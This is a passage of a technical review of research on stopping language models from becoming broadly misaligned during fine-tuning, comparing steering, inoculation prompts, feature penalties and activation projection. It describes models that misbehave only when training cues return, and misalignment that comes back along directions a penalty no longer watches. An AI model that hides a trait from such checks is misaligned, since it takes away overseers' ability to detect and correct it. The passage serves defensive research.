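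Steering and inoculation prompts have different effects on a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and trained it further on evil answers. Compared with training without a defense, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. A likely reason is that such a model already predicts evil answers well, so a prompt can't make them much more likely, while a strong vector still overshoots and pushes the trait down. Single prompts did somewhat better on a less evil model, but still much worse than steering.

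Prompting is often better than steering at prevention. With one fixed prompt, the evil score after training was 1.7. It rose to 31.6 when each example got one of three prompts, and to 75.7 when each got one of ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, with strengths chosen so that both methods allowed a similar amount of harmless learning, the score was 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering.

A prompt can't inoculate against a behavior that it can't elicit. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by using a weight update instead of a prompt. They train one LoRA update on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second update on the task. They then discard the first update. This is a weight-space counterpart of preventative steering, but the harmful shift $\Delta W a$ varies with the input, while preventative steering adds a constant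 $\varepsilon v$.

The goal of one test was for the model to learn French from answers written in a cipher without learning the cipher. The original model couldn't write the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed. All three versions of the adapter worked. Preventative steering succeeded in two of three tests with traits that prompts couldn't elicit. Across nine setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, one version of the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large the advantage is.

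### What else steering blocks, and what it misses

The cost of a strong vector is easiest to see in the models that Grant and colleagues trained on evil answers in capital letters. These are results on a second set of questions:

| Strength of the evil vector | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

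No strength of the added direction kept the model from learning evil behavior while still letting it learn to write in capitals. A single inoculation prompt did no better, with an evil score of 1.8 and 2.4% capitals. But how selective a prompt is depends heavily on the training recipe. With a different recipe, one evil prompt blocked 90% of the evil while letting the model learn 39% as much capitalization as it did without a defense.

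Models still learn some traits when the direction is added. A hallucination vector at $\varepsilon = 9$ lowered the hallucination score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 99.3 to 86.0, and one at $\varepsilon = 3$ lowered that of Qwen3-4B only from 99.2 to 98.5. Inoculation prompts lowered the two models' scores to 60.7 and 56.3, so the trait can be blocked at least partly.

The failure in Qwen3-4B was predictable from the gradient. Even without steering, the data pushed the model slightly away from the hallucination vector, so steering had no push toward it to reverse. The gradient measurement also correctly predicted that an evil vector would give some protection against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would give little against evil. A developer can run this check on a few hundred examples before training, but it isn't fully reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector reversed the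 gradient and still gave poor protection.

### Side effects on refusals

A steering vector can also change behavior that nobody was aiming at. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while steering with a hallucination vector. General ability hardly moved, with scores on a broad knowledge test varying by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength went from 0 to 3. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, changed enormously:

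| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | At strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector did much more to preserve refusals than to prevent hallucination. It may have helped preserve refusals because it contrasts inventing an answer with admitting ignorance, which is a bit like the contrast between complying and declining.

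Steering during training didn't preserve refusals consistently. On XSTest, another set of unsafe requests, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% at high steering strengths. Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion. In Llama, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

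Each setting had a single training run, so the small changes for sycophancy could be noise, but the drops for hallucination are too large to be noise. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering counteracted this. They did not compare the vector with a random one, so it's unclear how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

### How steering compares with other defenses

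Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering against emergent misalignment, where the developer wants the model to learn a narrow task without becoming broadly harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets while steering with a persona vector for "evil" at a strength of 5. They compared this method with inoculation prompting and with mixing good examples into the training data, among other methods.

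Their best way to choose the good examples used models that were already misaligned. For each candidate answer, they compared the loss under those models with the loss under the aligned model:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}}$$

The researchers added a small constant to the denominator. An answer with losses of 2.4 and 1.6 scores 0.5. High-scoring answers are those an aligned model would readily give and a misaligned one wouldn't. They dropped refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent, and added the top answers as an extra 5% of the training data. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset being tested.

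Each cell gives the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the rate on the narrow task:

| Training data | No defense | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.9% / 53.2% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
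| Security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 1.8% / 6.2% | 17.9% / 14.7% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

Steering cut broad misalignment by 97% on average, slightly more than the selected examples did. But it also blocked much of the learning of the narrow task on three of the four datasets, while the selected examples preserved it. Each result comes from a single run, although the pattern is clear. Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Grant and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a general instruction to be evil doesn't elicit the subtle bad advice in these datasets. Inoculation prompting worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model.

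Preventative steering did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks in supervised fine-tuning, and the model scored higher on questions in Faroese than with ordinary training (48.8% versus 41.6%). But steering did prevent learning in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 66.3% to 90.7%, and inoculation prompting raised it to 91.0%. With an evil vector, accuracy was 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5. The vector probably does more harm in reinforcement learning because the model has to learn from answers it writes while steered, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the answers.

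### Is the trait merely tied to the training context?

A model could pass all of these tests by learning to misbehave only when the vector or prompt is present. The trait would still be in the weights, and a similar cue could trigger it.

Inoculation prompting does have this problem. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. Without that prompt, the model largely behaved well on the standard questions. But harmless system prompts, such as one calling it a truth-seeking AI, brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

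They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was removed, but those seven did so nearly every time when it was restored. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, though the rates varied a lot between training runs.

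The effect is weaker when the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the exact prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect. These results may partly explain why inoculation has worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own reasoning and answers. *Conditional misalignment* reports that Anthropic found the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and has begun using it to train Claude.

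*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that cues from the training context still raised misalignment when an invented token replaced the prompt's ordinary words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that best revived a behavior put the model in internal states close to those it had during inoculated training. Similarity of wording predicted revival less well. This is a correlation, but it suggests that developers can't find all the dangerous prompts by looking for wording similar to the original.

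Mixing in good examples has a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Models trained with the selected examples that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison therefore also need testing on prompts that contain cues from the training data.

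*Conditional misalignment* did not cover preventative steering, so the best evidence on steering comes from Grant and colleagues. Random vectors failed to protect the model, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a vector protects only by marking the training context. If any marker were enough, a random vector should protect as well as an evil one.

Most of the evil behavior that remained after steering was tied to the system prompt used in training. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with that same prompt. When they switched to Qwen's default prompt, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Testing only with the default prompt would therefore have made the defense look nearly perfect.

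The missing capitals may have a similar cause. An evil vector supplies no capital letters, so the usual account doesn't explain why a strong one stops the model from learning to write in capitals. The model may learn to do so only when the vector is present. Adding the vector back to the finished model would test this for both the capitals and the evil. Requests to play a villain would be a more realistic test, since they may move the activations in the same direction as the vector did.

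Further training is another risk. The training data's push toward evil, measured without the vector, grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over the course of steered training. If a customer later fine-tuned the model on similar data with no defense, that training would probably push it toward evil more consistently than it would have pushed the original model.

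## When does controlling an activation direction fail?

A more obvious alternative to adding a harmful direction during training is to train the model to keep that direction weak. With either method, the developer assumes that the unwanted behavior depends on the chosen direction and will keep depending on it as the weights change. This assumption can fail because training can move the behavior to another direction, which is called re-encoding. It can also fail because a direction that controls a finished model may be of little use for predicting how fine-tuning changes the weights.

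### A penalty on twenty features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalizes a small set of internal features instead of a single persona vector. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The autoencoder has about 131,000 features, each with its own direction and strength.

To find the features behind emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and narrowed the list in three steps:

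1. Run the original model and the misaligned copy on 44 prompts. Keep the 250 features that fine-tuning strengthened most and the 250 that it weakened most.
2. Steer with each feature in both models. Keep up to 80 features that best make the original model misaligned and, with the sign reversed, make the misaligned copy behave better.
3. Test each remaining feature at many strengths, ignoring any strength that makes more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Keep the 20 features with the largest effect.

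They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with LoRA on the task loss plus a penalty, averaged over the answer tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{20} \max\big(0,\; s_k\,(z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})\big)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text. The sign $s_k$ is +1 if misalignment strengthens the feature and −1 if misalignment weakens it. Suppose a feature with $s_k = +1$ has a strength of 2 in the original model. The penalty is $\lambda$ if training raises that strength to 3, and zero if training lowers it to 1.5.

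Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to a separate set of prompts were misaligned. A penalty strength of $\lambda = 1{,}000$ cut this to 21%, and $\lambda = 100{,}000$ cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. With the layers above layer 20 frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from six other kinds of training data, such as bad legal and health advice. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average, and the reduction reached about 95% at high strengths. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The penalty was fairly selective, since it reduced the narrow bad advice the models were trained to give by only about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, the penalty offered a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation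 prompting or a penalty on output drift.

The steering tests were important. Penalizing 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 features that had changed most, without testing their effects, reduced it only partly. Many features that change during harmful fine-tuning evidently have little to do with the harm.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of the answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not regained their strength, and a developer watching only the penalty would have missed the misalignment.

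Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the layers above layer 20 during training, so its return does not require those layers to learn to produce misaligned answers from harmless activations. The researchers also took the model in which misalignment had returned and, for every token it generated, replaced the layer-20 activation with the one the original model would have computed. This eliminated the misaligned answers without making any answers incoherent, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The misaligned answers therefore depended on something in the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activation.

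Another possibility is that the features had changed meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately, which is some evidence against this, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still has the same effect on behavior.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu favor the explanation that the first 20 layers had learned to carry misalignment along directions outside the penalized set. When they repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned, they found 20 new features at layer 20, with about 60% of the steering effect of the old ones. Penalizing a larger set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. This fits their explanation, but larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, so some of the gain may come from penalizing more features.

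### Why training finds another direction

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain re-encoding with a very small network. An encoder $W$ turns the input $x$ into activations, a fixed projection $P$ removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a readout $w$ makes the prediction:

$$\hat y = w^\top P W x$$

Let $\delta$ be the change in the loss for a small change in the prediction. Gradient descent then changes the encoder at the rate

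$$\dot W = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x^\top]$$

This is the usual weight gradient, an activation gradient times an input, except that the projection has removed part of the activation gradient. The column of $W$ that responds to the unwanted feature $x_u$ therefore changes by $-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u]$. The average $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u]$ isn't zero as long as the unwanted feature would improve the predictions.

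For example, suppose there are two activations, $P$ removes the first, and $w = (1, 2)$, so $Pw = (0, 2)$. If $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u] = -0.3$, the encoder's response to the unwanted feature changes at a rate of $(0, 0.6)$. The first activation's response to the feature doesn't change, but from the first training step the second activation begins to encode the feature as well. This new encoding appears along a direction the readout already uses.

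In the earlier toy example, blocking $d$ in the activations stopped the behavior because the behavior had to pass through $d$. Here the readout can read the same information from another direction, so a fixed block does not stop the behavior.

### Recomputing the direction as it moves

If the direction moves, a developer can keep recomputing it. Fel and colleagues' main test of how often to recompute it involved image backgrounds, not a language model's character. They trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds. In all 2,066 training images, water birds appeared against water and land birds against land, so a model could get every label right from the background alone.

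The researchers computed a background direction $v$ from 64 birds, each shown against both backgrounds. They then penalized the model's reliance on that direction. In the simplest version, the penalty is the average of

$$(\nabla s \cdot v)^2$$

where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the classification score $s$ with respect to the activation. The model can still represent the background, but its answer shouldn't change when the activation moves along $v$.

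The measure of success was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%. A penalty on a fixed direction improved on this, but the background's actual direction moved away from the penalized one during training. With the direction recomputed every 100 steps, the penalties tested at the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%.

The faster the model re-encodes the background, the more often the direction needs to be recomputed. In one comparison, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With 5,000 steps between updates, the model's reliance on the background grew back each time. How fast the model re-encodes a feature depends on the learning rate and on how much the feature would still reduce the loss, so developers can't assume that a 50-step interval will suit language models.

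Refreshing the direction can also damage what the model is supposed to learn. The new encoding grows along a direction that the readout already uses, so removing that direction can remove wanted information too. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small simulated network where they removed the direction completely instead of penalizing it. When they recomputed the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, each new removal cut accuracy to about 50% (chance level), although 65% was possible without the unwanted feature.

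Recomputing the direction every ten steps or fewer instead led the network to use the unwanted feature in a form that no single direction captures. Accuracy stayed near 80% after a new removal only because the network was still using the feature this way. A linear probe, which looks for one direction, recovered almost nothing about the feature, while a small neural network recovered nearly all of it.

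For example, suppose a wanted feature $c$ and an unwanted feature $x_u$ are each +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the activations store $c$ and the product $c x_u$. The average of $c x_u$ is zero whether $x_u$ is +1 or −1, so a difference of means gives no direction to remove. But a later nonlinear layer can recover the unwanted feature, because $c \times c x_u = x_u$. In a single run, the simulated network learned an approximate version of this product. Something similar happened in DINOv2 when the researchers used a standard linear method to erase the background at an intermediate layer. A nonlinear probe could still detect the background there almost perfectly, and two layers later a linear probe could detect it again.

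Fel and colleagues also applied a reliance penalty to sycophancy in a language model. OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during DPO, meaning that it more often changes its answer to a factual question when a user objects. A judge model flagged fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, so filtering those out barely helped. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy close to its pre-DPO level, and the model still gained most of the abilities DPO normally teaches.

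This is encouraging because the method didn't require harmful examples that anyone could label. However, the method worked with both a fixed direction and a recomputed one, so the result doesn't show that language models need the direction to be recomputed. The original direction also still detected sycophancy fairly well after training. Training was one pass at a low learning rate, which may have left little time for re-encoding. The misalignment in Llama had also returned only with longer training.

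### The same data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Recomputing a direction helps only if fine-tuning produces the behavior through that direction. An Oxford study by Drake and Eberstadt suggests that whether it does can depend on the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure-code examples with either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning. Averaged over four training runs, 3.4% of all answers were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the version of the model without chat training, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%.

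They also varied the rank of the LoRA update. To see whether the models had moved toward a misaligned persona, they measured the cosine similarity between each model's shift in activations and a persona direction. They computed this direction as the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Shift toward the persona |
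|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Each LoRA row is a single run, which is why rank 32 shows 5.1% here instead of 3.4%. The trend is still clear. LoRA with a small rank moved the model toward the persona, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model away from the persona, but full fine-tuning on *secure* code moved it away by nearly the same amount. The shift therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code, and it doesn't show that moving away from the persona prevented misalignment. The LoRA comparison is more informative because insecure code moved the model toward the persona and secure code didn't.

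The low rate after full fine-tuning could also be an artifact, because these models answer many ordinary questions with code, which rarely counts as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt checked this in the coding version of Qwen by asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to 88%. Only two of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned, so answering in code probably doesn't explain the low rate.

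Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, though. On bad medical advice, it made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with 1% on good advice. The insecure-code result also may not apply to other models. Wang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on the same code produced no more than about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. The contrast between the two methods is therefore well supported only for one size of one model family, trained on one dataset.

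### Steering away can make the behavior stronger

Drake and Eberstadt next steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then removed the steering for the test. The model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time after training with steering, compared with 24.2% after training without it. The increase ranged from 23 to 27 percentage points across three training runs. Training with steering along random directions instead gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

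This is the reverse of preventative steering. During training, the weights compensate for what the steering subtracts, and that compensation remains when the steering stops. The result is therefore strong evidence that the direction matters to what the model learns from medical advice, even though subtracting it, the obvious way to control it, made the model worse.

An attempt to cause misalignment by steering *toward* the persona during fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering along a random direction. Adding a persona direction to a finished model did have an effect, however. In a test at 32 billion parameters, adding the direction from one misaligned model to another model that had not trained on insecure code produced an average of 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

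Drake and Eberstadt conclude that a direction can produce a behavior in a finished model even if it cannot install that behavior through training. This may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The usual account of preventative steering predicts the same failure, because the steering already supplies the persona. They also ran the test only once, on the 7-billion-parameter model, in which insecure code causes little misalignment anyway.

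Removing the persona direction after training worked better but did not eliminate the misaligned behavior. In the 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, projecting the direction out of the activations in a band of later layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Projecting the persona direction out of every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. This was one training run, but it suggests that the direction accounts for much of the behavior and that the model can also produce the behavior in other ways.

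### Why look at the structure of the weight update?

If the direction alone doesn't explain what training does, the size of the weight update might. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the starting weights and $\theta$ the current ones. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength, while the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. The penalty clearly limited what the model learned, but misalignment was near zero to begin with. The experiment therefore shows only that making the update smaller doesn't *create* misalignment. It can't show whether a smaller update would prevent misalignment in a model that would otherwise develop it.

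Their explanation is that the structure of the update matters more than its size. A low-rank update can change a matrix in only a few directions, which may not be enough to build a new mechanism for writing insecure code. Strengthening a persona the model already has could reduce the loss more easily, but it affects answers on every subject. Full fine-tuning can build a separate mechanism that operates mainly when the model writes code.

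Weight measurements provide some support for this. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each update lay along the persona direction compared with a random direction. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either. To check whether full fine-tuning had first strengthened the persona and then suppressed it, they measured misalignment at eight points during training, and it never exceeded 0.75%. When they kept only the largest SVD components of the finished update, these also moved the model away from the persona.

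Keeping more parts of the medical update, by contrast, brought back more misalignment, until the rate approached that of the full model. The behavior therefore seems to be spread over many parts of the update, which would explain why no single direction accounts for it. But a more direct measurement was inconclusive, because the update lay only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as much along the persona direction as along an unrelated sentiment direction.

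This account also has to explain why full fine-tuning confines insecure code but not medical advice. The harm in the medical answers is more obvious, but that can't be the whole reason, because misalignment didn't rise steadily with how explicit the harm was. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give bad medical advice already brings the model close to general misalignment, so extra capacity doesn't help. They had no good direct measure of that closeness. Instead, they measured how much the training loss changed when they moved the fully fine-tuned model's activations along the persona direction:

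| Training data | How explicit the harm is (rating) | Sensitivity of the loss to the persona | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by sensitivity gives the right order, but a random ranking would do that one time in 24. This version of the test also requires the finished model, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether to start training.

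A similar measurement before training is more useful in principle. In the original 32-billion-parameter model, moving activations toward the persona reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52 compared with about zero for a random direction. This fits the idea that shifting toward the persona is an easy way to reduce the loss during training. However, the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the effect was not specific to insecure code.

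Most of these tests of the mechanism used a single training run, and all of them used Qwen2.5. They make the explanation plausible, but they don't separate the effect of the update's structure from the effects of other differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Removing the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt did find a way to use the direction for prevention. Their method, persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, uses a projection to remove the persona direction from the activations in the later layers at every training step. After training, the developer removes the projection and uses the model normally. The method is a form of concept ablation, which means removing chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning.

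In a test using rank-32 LoRA on insecure code in the 32-billion-parameter model, projecting out the direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model also kept most of the narrow task, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random projection. This was one run with 800 answers, so 1.6% represents about 13 misaligned answers and 4.4% about 35. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs to be repeated with other training seeds.

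The persona direction came from models that LoRA fine-tuning had already made misaligned. A developer using the same method would need a trial run that produced the unwanted behavior before starting the protected training run.

Drake and Eberstadt warn against using this method on openly harmful data such as the medical advice, because steering away from the persona backfired there. That may be too pessimistic, because steering and projection are different operations. If steering subtracts 2 units, training can offset it by changing the weights to add 2 more. A projection removes the component along the direction however large it becomes, so adding more of it doesn't reduce the loss. The model could still re-encode the persona along another direction, but training wouldn't push it to overshoot along the original one. In Nadaf's experiment, projecting out a whole persona subspace throughout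 training prevented broad misalignment. Running persona-orthogonal fine-tuning on the medical data, for long enough that any re-encoding could appear, would settle the question.

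## What happens when the same subspace is blocked in activations and in weight updates?

The most direct way to compare the two approaches is to block the same unwanted directions in the activations during one training run and in the weight updates during another. Nadaf did this with the persona subspace described earlier, which came from the model before any harmful training. Blocking the subspace in the activations prevented broad misalignment completely, while blocking it in the weight updates had no effect. The weight result is less informative than it seems, because training probably changes the weights very little along those directions anyway.

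### One subspace, two kinds of block

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on reckless financial advice. For the activation block, let the columns of $Q$ be the persona directions at one layer, of which there are at most four. At layers 18, 24 and 30, a projection replaced the residual stream at every token with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

Backpropagation multiplies the activation gradient by the same projection matrix, $I - QQ^\top$, so earlier layers get no training signal through the persona directions at those points. After training, Nadaf removed the projection and then tested the model.

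For the weight block, LoRA trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. Nadaf combined the persona directions from the three layers into one set $U$ of at most 12 directions. In LoRA's update $\Delta W = BA$, the matrix $B$ determines what the update can write, so the filter acted on its gradient at every step:

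$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B$$

Another run did the opposite and kept only $UU^\top \nabla B$, so that the update could write along the persona directions and nowhere else.

The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to questions outside finance, averaged over 83 prompts. The last column gives the rate in the matching model without any block:

| What the method blocked | When | Misaligned answers | Without the block |
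|---|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace in activations | During training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace in activations | During training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace in weight gradient | During training | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Everything except the persona subspace in weight gradient | During training | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace in activations | After training | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Random subspace in activations | After training | 28.2% | 27.9% |

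The 0.0% comes from three training runs and 2,100 answers, and it held up in several variations. The model trained with the projection showed no misalignment at any of four checkpoints, while the model trained without it reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through training. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. This is encouraging because misalignment returned on a second pass when Ustaomeroglu and Qu only penalized a set of features. Training on advice about extreme sports gave 0.0% with the projection and 25.9% without it.

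The persona directions also overlap with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf removed the overlap from the persona directions and repeated the run, and the rate was still 0.0%.

The random subspace does not control for how heavily the model uses the removed directions. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream contain about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona directions contain much more. Removing heavily used directions could change training regardless of what they represent. A better control would remove directions that the model uses equally but that are unrelated to character. Nadaf did not run this control and used only one random subspace.

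In the run where weight updates could write *only* along the persona directions, which are 12 of the 5,120 output directions, the trained model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. Writing along these directions may therefore be enough to cause some misalignment, but the other weight run shows that this isn't necessary. There was no comparison run restricted to 12 random directions, so it's unclear whether the persona directions are special in this respect.

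### Why timing made such a difference

Nadaf's activation projection removed all of the misalignment when applied during training, but only 36% of it (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%) when applied to a model that was already misaligned.

One explanation is that a misaligned model has several ways of producing the behavior, and only some of them pass through the persona subspace. Projection during training would have stopped the other ways from developing too. Nadaf also considers a simpler explanation, that the projection is a weaker operation when applied to a finished model.

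Some evidence supports the simpler explanation. The projection acts at only three of 48 layers, so in a finished model the layers between them and those after layer 30 can write the persona back into the residual stream. Nadaf describes a study by Soligo and colleagues in which removing a misalignment direction at one layer of a finished model cut misaligned answers from 17% to 4%, while removing it at every layer cut them to 0.25%. Running Nadaf's projection at every layer of the misaligned model would show how much of the remaining 64% depends on the persona subspace.

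### Did the protected model learn anything?

The largest problem with the activation result is that the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, which was the narrow task. Nadaf measured performance on this task as the share of on-topic answers that the judge scored below 50 for alignment. That share fell from 90.2% to zero, although the experiment's plan allowed a loss of at most five percentage points.

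We can't tell from this measure what the model lost, because it uses the same alignment score as the main result. An answer counts as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30 on a general question, and as successful bad advice if it scores below 50 on a financial one. If a method raises nearly every score into the nineties, both rates fall to roughly zero.

The same problem affects the test of a model trained on good medical advice. The model kept 100% of its narrow task under the projection, but success meant scoring *at least* 50, so raising the scores guaranteed that result.

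At least three explanations fit these results. The simplest is that the model learned almost nothing from the harmful data. Its answers averaged 93.4 for alignment, while the original model's averaged about 95 when Nadaf added a small random vector to its activations. A defense that works by stopping the model from learning would be little use to a customer.

It's also possible that the model lost all ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf had a suitable test, with 120 requests for things like villain dialogue and explanations of malware, but never ran it on the protected model. The study also didn't test that model's general ability. The model's answers were fluent, with coherence rising from 86 to 96, but a model can lose other skills and still write fluently.

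The remaining possibility is that the model learned to give reckless advice, but only while the projection was running. Nadaf reports that the original model's activations have a negative component along the persona directions, which puts them on the careful side. Suppose that component is −2. The projection changes it to 0, which moves the activations 2 units toward recklessness, much as preventative steering does by adding a vector. Training then adjusts the weights while the component is held at 0. When the projection is removed, the component returns to −2, which could suppress what the model learned.

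Testing the protected model with the projection switched back on would check this. If the bad advice reappeared, the harmful behavior would still be in the weights, and a prompt that moved the activations in the same direction might bring it out. Nadaf's list of runs doesn't include that test.

Projection can leave the narrow task mostly intact. When Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction, the model kept most of its insecure coding, although some broad misalignment remained. The difference may come from the data. Giving reckless financial advice is arguably one way of being a reckless person, so blocking that character would also block the task, whereas writing code with hidden flaws doesn't require that character.

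### Three edits that failed

Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from the weights, either after training or before any training, but none of the edits worked. Nadaf measured their effects by the margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, on prompts unrelated to the training data. A rise of 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms, means the misaligned answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one.

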